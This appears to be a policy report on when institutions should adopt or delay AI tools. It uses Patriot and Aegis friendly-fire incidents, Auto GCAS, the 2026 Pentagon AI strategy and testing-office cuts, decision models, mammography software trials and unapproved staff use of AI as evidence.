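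Caution is easier to defend when regulators approve AI for others than when they use it themselves to look for danger. If a tool suggests which factory to inspect first, the company loses nothing unless an inspector finds a violation, and the inspector's evidence can stand up in court without the tool. An agency therefore needs less proof before trying such a tool than it would for a diagnostic device, if it keeps inspecting some of the factories the tool ranks as safe.

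## Militaries: the same technology under different routines

An armed force buys its own weapons, writes the rules for using them, trains the crews and does much of the testing. Its routines therefore influence what a tool does more than any outside regulator does. The US Army and Navy each operate an air defense system that can fire missiles without waiting for a person's approval. The systems work in much the same way, but the services built different routines around them, as Barley's two hospitals did around identical CT scanners. Both systems have shot down aircraft that posed no threat.

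### Patriot and Aegis

The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors toward those that look hostile. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare how the two services run them. In both systems, operators can identify each radar contact themselves or let the software do it from the contact's position, speed and electronic signals. The software can then propose a target and wait for a person to fire, or fire by itself unless a person stops it.

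| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way to operate | Automatic firing was the default in 2002 guidance | People make the main decisions |
| Identifying a contact | Crews learned to trust the system's label | Several qualified sailors work on it, even in automatic modes |
| Training | Rote drills | A manual warned that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft could fail |
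| Deadliest known error | Three allied airmen killed in 2003 | 290 civilians killed in 1988 |

The Army's trust in Patriot's automatic mode grew over time. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience with the system, describes this change in *Patriot Wars*. Engineers adapted the mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where nearly every contact would be hostile. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance to crews was not to use the automatic mode.

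In the Gulf War of 1991, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each step. The Army was proud of the results, and afterward it gave its crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about what research on automation implied for air defense, but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

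### The shootings of 2003

On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The Patriot's software had labeled the plane an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile without hurting anyone. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

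A safeguard that the Army added after the Tornado shooting contributed to the Navy pilot's death. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. Radar interference then created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that crews should prepare, but because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The director either did not know that the safeguard had made this order an order to fire, or forgot it under pressure.

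Accounts of the Tornado shooting differ on whether a person had to approve the launch. Breaking Defense, a defense news site, reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, which required no approval. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the shot at a wrongly identified target.

Hawley argues that the difference matters less than it seems, because an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic. Pentagon policy required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined it, and Hawley writes that in practice it could mean little more than "a warm body" at the console. Before 2003, training concentrated on getting crews certified to join the duty rotation, and instructors judged readiness by how well crews performed set procedures.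 Certified soldiers had the authority to stop a launch but little practice in deciding when to do so. Even a well-trained crew would struggle to stay alert in a job that the general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 engagements, an error rate of 18%. With so few engagements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. Other accounts count three in 12 because they include the F-16 episode, although in that case the aircraft fired on the Patriot.

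After the second shooting, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorization, even in self-defense. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get authorization, so the rule largely took Patriot out of the war, and it was lucky that no more missiles came. The Army later added checks to the chain of decisions, taught crews to question the system's labels and added incidents like those of 2003 to training. But as of 2017 it had not made training much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. In tests of new software, crews still made the same kind of mistakes when events didn't follow the script.

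### The case against the software's makers

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that explanations like this start too late. Engineers and procurement officials make most of the decisions that affect safety when they settle what the software will do, often a decade or more before an accident. The Pentagon has usually bought software by the "waterfall" method, in which contractors fix the requirements, then design, build and test in sequence. Soldiers and sailors try the product near the end, when changing it is slow and expensive.

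According to Ding, this causes accidents in three ways. Operators get displays that are hard to read under pressure. Developers never learn how crews will use the system, so they miss some of its dangers. And when testers find a danger, it may be too late to redesign the software.

The Patriot missile system's history provides evidence for the second and third. In 1991 a Patriot failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia, because of a timing error that grew worse the longer the computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew of the fault and had written a fix, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system for so long. In 2003 the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft performed poorly, a problem that had also been seen earlier, in training exercises. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, said it was puzzled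 that nobody had pushed through a fix.

Before the war, testers found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the developers did not correct the fault and the Army did not teach crews about it. Doing either might have saved the Tornado's crew, so the case fits both explanations equally well. Hawley also shares part of Ding's view and calls the Pentagon's fixed sequence of development an "irreversible waterfall."

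Ding's other cases support the same conclusion. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of an oil tanker, and ten sailors died. Its crew steered by touch screen and became confused about which station controlled the propellers. The Navy had modernized the controls without consulting its own experts on how people use machines. Crews surveyed afterward overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. By contrast, the Air Force's software team, Kessel Run, had worked with users to build a flight-planning tool in short cycles. When the tool faltered during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the team made several repairs within 12 hours.

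This evidence has a weakness common to accident research. Anyone who traces an accident back far enough will probably find a questionable design decision, and Ding does not compare the accident rates of waterfall and other software. The one favorable case covers 17 days of a task in which errors were less likely to kill anyone.

### The Vincennes as a test of both accounts

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off and headed toward it. About four minutes after the plane appeared on radar, the captain decided to fire. All 290 people on the plane died. The ship's Aegis system had correctly shown the plane climbing, as an airliner would, but the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship like an attacker.

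The Navy's routine guarded against trusting machines too much but did not prevent the shooting, which suggests that overtrust was not the main danger. People made the decision, and they got it wrong while the software had it right. Kahn and colleagues accept this, and conclude that training people to be skeptical of a machine does not protect them from misreading it under extreme stress. Their evidence about the Navy's routine is also weaker than it looks, because the training manual they quote dates from 1991, three years after the shooting. The same manual instructed sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and it did not identify itself, so a crew following it could distrust its equipment and still be quick to fire.

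Ding's account better explains why the crew made this particular mistake. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued for a display showing how fast a contact was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. By Jaffe's account, the Navy's review of the written software requirements consisted of one meeting of a few hours.

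The software may also have confused the crew more directly. According to one reconstruction, Aegis automatically gave the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one to a US Navy plane landing far away, without alerting the crew to the change. A sailor who asked about the old number would have heard that the aircraft was descending.

Hindsight doesn't explain all of this criticism. Congress's auditors finished their interviews on Aegis testing four months before the shooting and published their findings three weeks after it. They listed many limits on the tests, including that crews could often guess when a mock attack would come and from where.

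But the display can't be the whole cause either, because other Aegis crews used the same design for years without shooting down an airliner. On the Vincennes, one officer responsible for the ship's weapons was reportedly uncomfortable with computers and stuck paper notes on the screen. Most likely, the design made the mistake easy, and stress, inexperience and the expectation of an attack then led the crew to fire. It would be easier to divide the blame if the Navy had published how often other crews misread the altitude and held their fire. The Army hasn't published how often Patriot crews correctly refused to shoot either. Without those figures, nobody can say which service's routine was safer, and the comparison is harder still because Patriot crews had less time to decide.

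### A system that watches the pilot

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is software that monitors a human, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they lose track of where it is or pass out in a hard turn, and such crashes have caused most F-16 pilot deaths. Auto GCAS compares the plane's predicted path with a digital terrain map. Just before a crash becomes unavoidable, it takes the controls, rolls the wings level and pulls up. The pilot can override it.

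Engineers from the Air Force, NASA and what is now Lockheed Martin began testing early versions of the software on a modified F-16 in the 1980s. By 1998 a joint test program with Sweden had shown that it could prevent crashes while seldom interfering with normal flying. The Air Force began installing it in operational F-16s in 2014.

During those 16 years, many pilots disliked the idea of a computer taking the controls, particularly when flying low in combat. Older F-16s had analog flight computers that could not run the software. The system also competed with radars and weapons for upgrade money. Pressure from the top helped. In 2003 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told the services to halve their accident rates, and another round of flight tests followed, ending in 2010.

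In 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn, and Auto GCAS pulled the F-16 out of a steep dive. By the early 2020s the Air Force credited the software with saving more than ten F-16 pilots, a little over one a year. At that rate, having it from 1998 might have saved 15 to 20 more, although some of the delay was necessary to refine the software and replace the computers. The F-35 received the system faster, in 2019, about seven years ahead of plan.

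Auto GCAS avoids Patriot's main problem because it doesn't need an alert person to catch its errors. A mistaken pull-up usually only spoils a maneuver, while a mistaken Patriot launch can kill a friendly crew. Auto GCAS's designers ranked avoiding crashes third, after doing no harm and not getting in the pilot's way, so pilots had little reason to switch it off. Its benefit is also unusually easy to prove, because a flight recorder shows where the plane was heading and when the software took over, whereas a hospital can rarely show that a patient would have died without an alert.

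### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon's current leaders see delays like that one as the greater danger. On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued an AI strategy signed by Secretary Pete Hegseth. It creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. It requires the department's AI office to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release. It states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The strategy doesn't define alignment, a term AI researchers use for how well a system's behavior matches what people intend.

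The main argument for this is competition. Hegseth expects AI to change how wars are fought within a decade, and commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version could fall behind an enemy using this year's. The strategy also treats use as a way to learn, with units trying a tool, reporting problems within days and getting a better version. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for the board, has argued that the department historically used too little AI (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*). The stalled predictive maintenance programs and the history of Auto GCAS support that complaint.

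Critics object mainly to what counts as a barrier. The strategy's list of "blockers" includes test and evaluation, certification and the security approvals that software needs before it joins a network. Hegseth called such barriers "operational risks" in a speech (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a law article, argues that the strategy wrongly assumes that more oversight always reduces speed, and that the strategy turns safeguards from a minimum into something officials can negotiate away. The article also criticizes a requirement that AI contracts allow "any lawful use," because this moves responsibility for managing risk from the company to the government.

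Ding's argument is partly right. The waterfall method lacked quick feedback from users, which might have produced a better Aegis display. But users notice confusing screens far more readily than rare errors. Patriot crews fired in only 11 engagements during the 2003 campaign, too few to learn from experience which labels to doubt. The earlier tests had already found the fault that killed the Tornado's crew.

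Whether 30 days is enough depends on the task. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials, or 100 a day for a month, for a 95% chance of seeing the error even once. Software can run that many trials in an afternoon if the model summarizes documents, but nobody can run 3,000 realistic exercises with missile crews in a month. The strategy sets the same 30-day goal for models at every level of the force, so its effect on safety depends on which models advise people who fire weapons.

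### Independent testing

The office that would check this, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, had already shrunk. Congress created it in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of major weapons and report the results independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, eight months before the AI strategy, Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

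GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows the change and a partial recovery.

| | Before the order | After the order |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

A letter to Hegseth from two members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), cites a different page of the same audit for a starting number of 126 posts and omits the recovery to 45. With the lower starting figure, the ratio goes from about three programs per civilian post to nearly six, then back down to about four. Overseeing a third fewer programs helped the office keep the ratio from rising further, although GAO found that the program list shrank for several reasons.

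GAO found that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff took on more work than they could handle, and some oversaw kinds of weapons they did not know well. The order also ended support from an outside research institute that managed the office's test data, and staff could not access the data for about two months. GAO warned that weapons could arrive with undocumented shortcomings, but it did not report that any had.

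Some programs may also be avoiding the office. As of February 2026, it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track route for prototypes and quick fielding, and GAO raised the concern that the services might be using this route to avoid testing. New AI weapons could plausibly take this route because it is designed to be fast, but the published figures do not separate AI from other projects.

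Former senior officials, both defenders and critics of the office, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cuts could get weapons to troops sooner but weaken an independent check (*Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*). That check has since become harder for outsiders to see, because by July 31, 2026, the office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its website. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

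In a separate report from December 2025, GAO recommended bringing testers and users into weapons programs earlier, which is similar to Ding's remedy. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the congressional letter.

### The rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and a review of certain weapons. Neither that phrase nor the earlier "positive human control" has a clear definition. The January strategy does not mention the directive, but it requires the AI office to align all existing AI policy with the strategy. Because the directive is policy and not law, the Barrier Removal Board's stated powers appear to let it waive parts of the directive.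 The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft bill that would write the review process into law, putting it beyond the board's control. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it chose its targets. It would also ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. In the same draft, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the military down.

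The draft relies on the shrunken testing office to confirm that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions. It also only partly addresses the Patriot problem, because a crew could have a stop button, good data and a manual mode and still lack the training to know when to use them.

### Where fast adoption has gone

Of the strategy's seven leading projects, three are for fighting, two are for intelligence, and two are for general staff work. The fighting projects include AI agents that help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. The staff projects include GenAI.mil, a site meant to give three million civilian and military personnel access to commercial models. None of the seven has safety monitoring or independent testing as its stated purpose, although one builds simulations that testers could probably use.

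Later announcements follow the same pattern. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by December its planners had a memo with near-term deadlines (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). In October the Pentagon began a pilot that uses AI to manage classified information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*).

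| Use | What the public record shows |
|---|---|
| Targeting and planning | Leading projects with monthly progress reports, and a new command on the way |
| Office work | Commercial models available across the department, and a pilot for classified information |
| Forecasting equipment failures | Each service has an office in charge, but most of GAO's recommendations on measuring results were open in January 2026 |
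| Independent testing | About half the civilian posts of May 2025, and fewer programs under oversight |

This looks like misplaced adoption, but the public record isn't enough to prove it. The strategy has classified annexes, which might include safety work. The services can buy software that detects drift in military AI, but a catalogue entry doesn't show how many deployed models it monitors. The strategy calls for measures of "mission impact" as well as speed and usage, and a unit's commanders could choose to count avoided accidents as part of that impact.

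Militaries could publish better evidence without revealing secrets. The Air Force can count the pilots that Auto GCAS saved because it examines each near-crash and credits the software only when the flight data support it. There is no comparable public count of how often AI that recommends targets or plans operations was wrong, or how often a person caught the error. The Senate draft would create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could supply those numbers if crews report honestly and the Pentagon lets outsiders see the totals.

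## When delay protects and when it leaves risk unmanaged

Frances Kelsey's requests for more evidence kept thalidomide off the US market until its dangers became known. Her delay was protective, meaning that it prevented more harm than it allowed. The Air Force took 16 years to install automatic ground collision avoidance in its F-16s, and some pilots probably died because of the wait. A delay usually protects people by allowing time to gather evidence or by avoiding an irreversible loss. An institution deciding whether to delay adopting an AI tool can't be sure that waiting will be protective, but it can estimate most of the factors that determine whether it will.

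### The case for waiting

The argument for waiting has three premises: the tool may fail, waiting will reveal whether it does, and a mistaken adoption is hard to undo.

AI tools can fail, as Epic's first sepsis model did when it missed two thirds of cases at Michigan. But the risk of failure alone doesn't justify waiting. A hospital may do better to try a tool if it would quickly notice the tool failing and could switch it off in an afternoon.

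A hospital learns very little about a tool by waiting unless someone tests it on the hospital's own patients or another hospital publishes its results. If every hospital waits for the others to go first, none of them will know any more next year.

The difficulty of undoing a mistake varies most. An organization may have to cancel contracts and retrain people, and it sometimes loses the old safeguard, because staff who stop doing a check by hand get worse at it. The FDA can't take back a trade secret that its software failed to black out, and a Patriot crew can't undo a missile strike on a friendly aircraft. But an agency that dislikes its software's ranking of factories can go back to its old list.

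### A test for waiting

These premises can be combined into a rough test. Suppose an institution could adopt a tool now or wait T months, and let:

- p be the chance that the tool works
- h be the harm it prevents each month if it works
- c be the harm it causes each month if it doesn't
- K be the loss from undoing a wrong adoption

If the institution adopts now, there is a chance p that it prevents h of harm each month. There is also a chance 1 − p that it causes c each month until month T, when it discovers the failure and loses K by removing the tool. If it waits, it gains and loses nothing until month T, then adopts the tool only if it works. After month T the two paths are the same, so waiting is better when:

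T × [p × h − (1 − p) × c] < (1 − p) × K

The left side is the net harm the institution can expect to prevent by starting early, and the right side is the loss it can expect from having to reverse a mistake.

Suppose a tool has a 60% chance of working. It would prevent five serious injuries a month if it works and cause three a month if it doesn't, and the institution would know which after 12 months. Starting now prevents an expected 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8 injuries a month, or 21.6 over the year. If removing a failed tool would be as bad as K serious injuries, on top of those the tool had already caused, the expected harm from removal is 0.4 × K. Waiting is therefore better only if K exceeds 54.

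| Situation | Waiting wins if K exceeds |
|---|---|
| Original example | 54 |
| The truth emerges after 3 months | 13.5 |
| The tool has a 90% chance of working | 504 |
| The tool has a 30% chance of working | 0 |

Short delays are easier to justify because they give up less of the tool's potential benefit. In this example, when the tool's chance of working is below 37.5%, waiting is right even if removal costs nothing, because the tool would be expected to cause more injuries than it prevents.

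K also has to include the harm from removing a failing tool slowly. If the institution knew a tool was failing but took two more years to switch it off, at three injuries a month, the delay would add 72 injuries, enough to make waiting to adopt the better choice. An institution that is slow to remove failing tools therefore has more reason to be cautious about adopting new ones.

Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but the test is still useful if every plausible estimate of K is far from the threshold, for example if the staff who would have to remove the tool put K at five or ten. The test also helps explain why officials may wait too long. If they expect to be blamed only for the harm a tool causes, they will count c and K in full but give little weight to h.

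### When waiting teaches nothing

The test assumes that both paths show by month T whether the tool works. To see how much this assumption matters, suppose K is 100, the tool would be useful for five years, and a year of use would show whether it works.

| Choice | Expected injuries prevented over five years |
|---|---|
| Wait a year, learn the truth, adopt only if the tool works | 144 |
| Adopt now | 126 |
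| Wait a year, learn nothing, then adopt | 90 |

Waiting goes from the best choice to the worst if the institution learns nothing from it. The institution then takes the same gamble a year later and loses a year of expected benefit, which is 0.6 × 5 × 12 = 36 prevented injuries. The size of K doesn't affect that loss, because the institution risks K either way. If K were large enough to make adoption a bad bet, the institution should reject the tool until it had new evidence, since a delay with no plan to gather evidence would not help.

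Using the tool can also reveal a failure sooner than waiting for outside evidence. If staff would notice the failure within three months, while outside evidence would take 12, waiting is better in the original example only if K exceeds 81, rather than 54. But when staff act on an alert and rescue the patient, the alert can look like a false alarm, so a hospital could learn more about the tool's accuracy by testing it without acting on its alerts.

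### Economic models of irreversible adoption

Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn about its dangers. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can each switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to be disastrous. If the disaster happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back. Society learns about the danger at the same speed however many industries have adopted the technology, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

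Their numerical example starts with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't stop using it. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance to about 8%, and 40 years would lower it to about 3%. The best policy is to start with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up adoption as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one.

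If the technology improves 1.8 points faster, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement slows adoption in the model because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. Its benefits also keep growing, so society loses relatively little by starting a bit later. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the value of what the technology produces, faster improvement is instead a reason for faster adoption.

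Acemoglu and Lensman chose the values behind these figures to illustrate the model, and they stress that the real ones are very uncertain, so the figures are not a timetable for hospitals. The result also depends on irreversibility. If every industry could switch back as soon as disaster struck, there would be no reason in the model to wait once the new technology was more productive. A warning score on one ward is much closer to that reversible case than a technology that a whole economy depends on.

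Acemoglu and Lensman also find that private firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. As a remedy, they consider letting industries with low potential damage decide freely when to adopt, while barring those with high potential damage until a later date. A health regulator could apply this by allowing AI to schedule appointments some years before allowing it to set drug doses.

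Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm comes to light only through use. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 3 in each if it is harmful, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. If society could learn nothing, adoption would be worthwhile only if the chance of harm were below 33%. In Gans's model, society learns whether the technology is harmful after one period of full adoption. If it can then stop, adoption is worthwhile up to a chance of about 49%, because society will use the technology in the second period only if it proved harmless in the first. If society can't stop, it may be best to adopt only partway at first.

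Most oversight tools fall between these models. A hospital can find out how accurate a warning score is without acting on it, but it has to use the score to learn whether nurses will respond. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both kinds of learning, and for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed. In a hospital, these might include the gradual loss of a skill that staff no longer practice.

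Their solution is for the regulator to limit how far a company may expand a technology in each period, and to adjust that limit as evidence comes in. They prove that this gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company knows or how far the company's interests differ from the public's. Under their assumptions, it is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. But the proof requires that the regulator can measure how widely the company is using the technology and enforce the limit. A hospital has that control over its own wards, so it could start a tool on two of them and expand to eight only if the results were good.

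### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Mammography is a test case for these arguments because US clinics adopted one generation of software before they had good evidence, while Swedish researchers ran a large trial of a later one. The early software, computer-aided detection, marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray for a radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998 after promising tests on selected sets of mammograms.

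In 2001, radiologists used computer-aided detection software for fewer than 5% of US screening mammograms. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, increased its payment for the software in 2002. *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning* reports that by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and that the software costs more than $400 million a year to use.

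Researchers then examined what happened in ordinary clinics.

| Period | Mammograms | Result with the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1998–2002 | 429,345 | 20% more biopsies after clinics installed it, but no clear rise in cancers found |
| 1998–2006 | 1.6 million | Radiologists called back 8.9% of women instead of 8.4%, and sensitivity did not change |
| 2003–2009 | 625,625 | Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance |

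The figures for 1998 to 2006 come from a summary by NEJM Clinician. In the latest of the three studies, the 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. This subgroup result deserves some caution. None of the studies assigned women to the software at random, and radiologists may have used it more for difficult cases. The earliest study included only 156 women with cancer whose mammograms were read with the software, too few to rule out a real improvement in sensitivity.

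*Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports more favorable evidence from a randomized trial of 31,057 women. One radiologist using the software performed about as well as two radiologists working without it. Two readers normally find more small cancers than one, so the software probably helped those radiologists. Perhaps they used its marks more carefully than radiologists in busy US clinics did.

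Using the software's marks well took work. By the most optimistic estimate, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, and the radiologist would have to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it.

US clinics were also slow to give the software up. The first of the three studies, which was also the first large warning, appeared in 2007. In 2016, more than 92% of US facilities offering digital mammography still had such a system, according to *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* Medicare stopped paying for it in 2018. K may have looked small because a clinic could have switched the software off in minutes, but insurers gave clinics a reason to leave it on for 11 years after that first warning.

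Waiting would have protected at least the insurers here. They would have lost little by withholding the higher payment until clinics had shown a benefit, and the women would have had fewer unnecessary biopsies. The physicians Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, quoted by UCLA Health, call the episode "premature adoption" and want Medicare to pay for such tools only if patients do better. Medicare could also have paid only clinics that took part in a study, so that early use produced evidence.

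### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers tested newer AI in a randomized trial called MASAI before recommending it for routine screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the main results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram.

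The main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These include cancers that screening missed, and their rate helps show whether a rise in detection is useful. A program could detect more cancers by finding slow-growing ones that would never have hurt anyone. If it also finds dangerous cancers earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers.

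| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI was not much worse, meaning that the interval cancer rate would be no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI passed because the upper end was just under the 20% limit, but the trial did not prove that it reduces interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a range from a small increase to 0.70 fewer. The improvement in the share of cancers caught is less likely to be due to chance than the drop in interval cancers.

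Earlier reports from the trial found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). The workload result came out in 2023, before the interval cancer results. A screening program badly short of radiologists could reasonably have started using AI then, if it had kept checking for missed cancers.

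Almost five years passed between the first woman's enrollment and the main result. If AI does catch more cancers, some women outside the trial were diagnosed later because of that wait. But the delay was productive, because half of the participants had AI-supported screening throughout and the trial answered a question that years of routine use in the US had left open for the older software. It also limited the possible harm, since a dangerous flaw would have affected about 53,000 women rather than a whole country.

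The study doesn't show whether using the software means fewer women die. It made its comparison with readings by two radiologists, so a clinic where one radiologist reads each mammogram can't expect the same savings in work. Enrollment began in 2021, so a clinic buying software today will probably get a different version from the one tested.

### How delay becomes costlier

A test result applies to the version tested, and AI changes quickly. Older mammography software relied on image features that programmers had designed by hand, while newer software learns from the images which features matter. A clinic that had concluded from the earlier studies that software can't help radiologists would have been wrong about the newer software, even though its conclusion was correct for the older product. An organization that stops testing after reaching such a conclusion no longer collects the evidence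 that would change its mind, a pattern called the hot-stove effect.

Diagnosis may be changing in the same way. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which the company compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

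A hospital that rejected a diagnostic model two years ago should probably reconsider after results like these, but the results don't justify using such a system for every patient. Microsoft tested its own product, and specialists might have done better than generalists on hard cases in their own fields. Simulated patients don't forget symptoms or refuse tests, and simulations can't show whether real patients recover more often.

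Institutions could give every rejection an expiry date. A hospital, for example, could record which version it tested and why it said no, then repeat the test after a year or when a major new version appears. Approvals should expire too, since an update can make a tool worse. But the prospect of a better version is a poor reason to keep waiting, because another will probably be on the way next year.

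Delay also does more harm if the danger is growing. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Suppose, as a result, the harm a working security tool could prevent rose steadily from five to ten a month during the year of waiting. Waiting would then be the better choice only if K exceeded 99, up from 54 in the original example.

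That doesn't mean a hospital should rush to buy AI security software. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. For a hospital that hasn't installed its software updates, installing them is a cheaper and more certain remedy. A new AI tool can also give attackers another way in, which raises c as well as h.

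When an employer delays adopting AI, staff may use it anyway. For *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed leaders at 27 Australian communications, energy and water organizations between December 2025 and April 2026. These organizations were adopting advanced AI cautiously, but all except one reported that staff were using AI tools without approval. Some leaders estimated that 80% or 90% of staff did so. The users included administrators with special access to computer systems, and one interviewee admitted to preparing a technical report with unapproved AI.

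An institution that has approved no AI may still have staff who use it, without testing or records. Staff can send confidential data to an outside company, and investigators may be unable to tell later whether AI contributed to a mistake. If unapproved use caused one injury a month and an approved tool would prevent those injuries, waiting would be better in the original example only if K exceeded 84.

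An approved tool might not end unapproved use, though. Leaders told Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues that it continued after their organizations introduced official tools. The one organization that reported none had blocked unapproved tools early and thoroughly, but its staff could still have been using AI on their own phones. No major incidents or unapproved AI running safety-critical systems came up in the interviews. However, the interviews didn't cover hospitals, and senior managers may not know exactly what their staff do.

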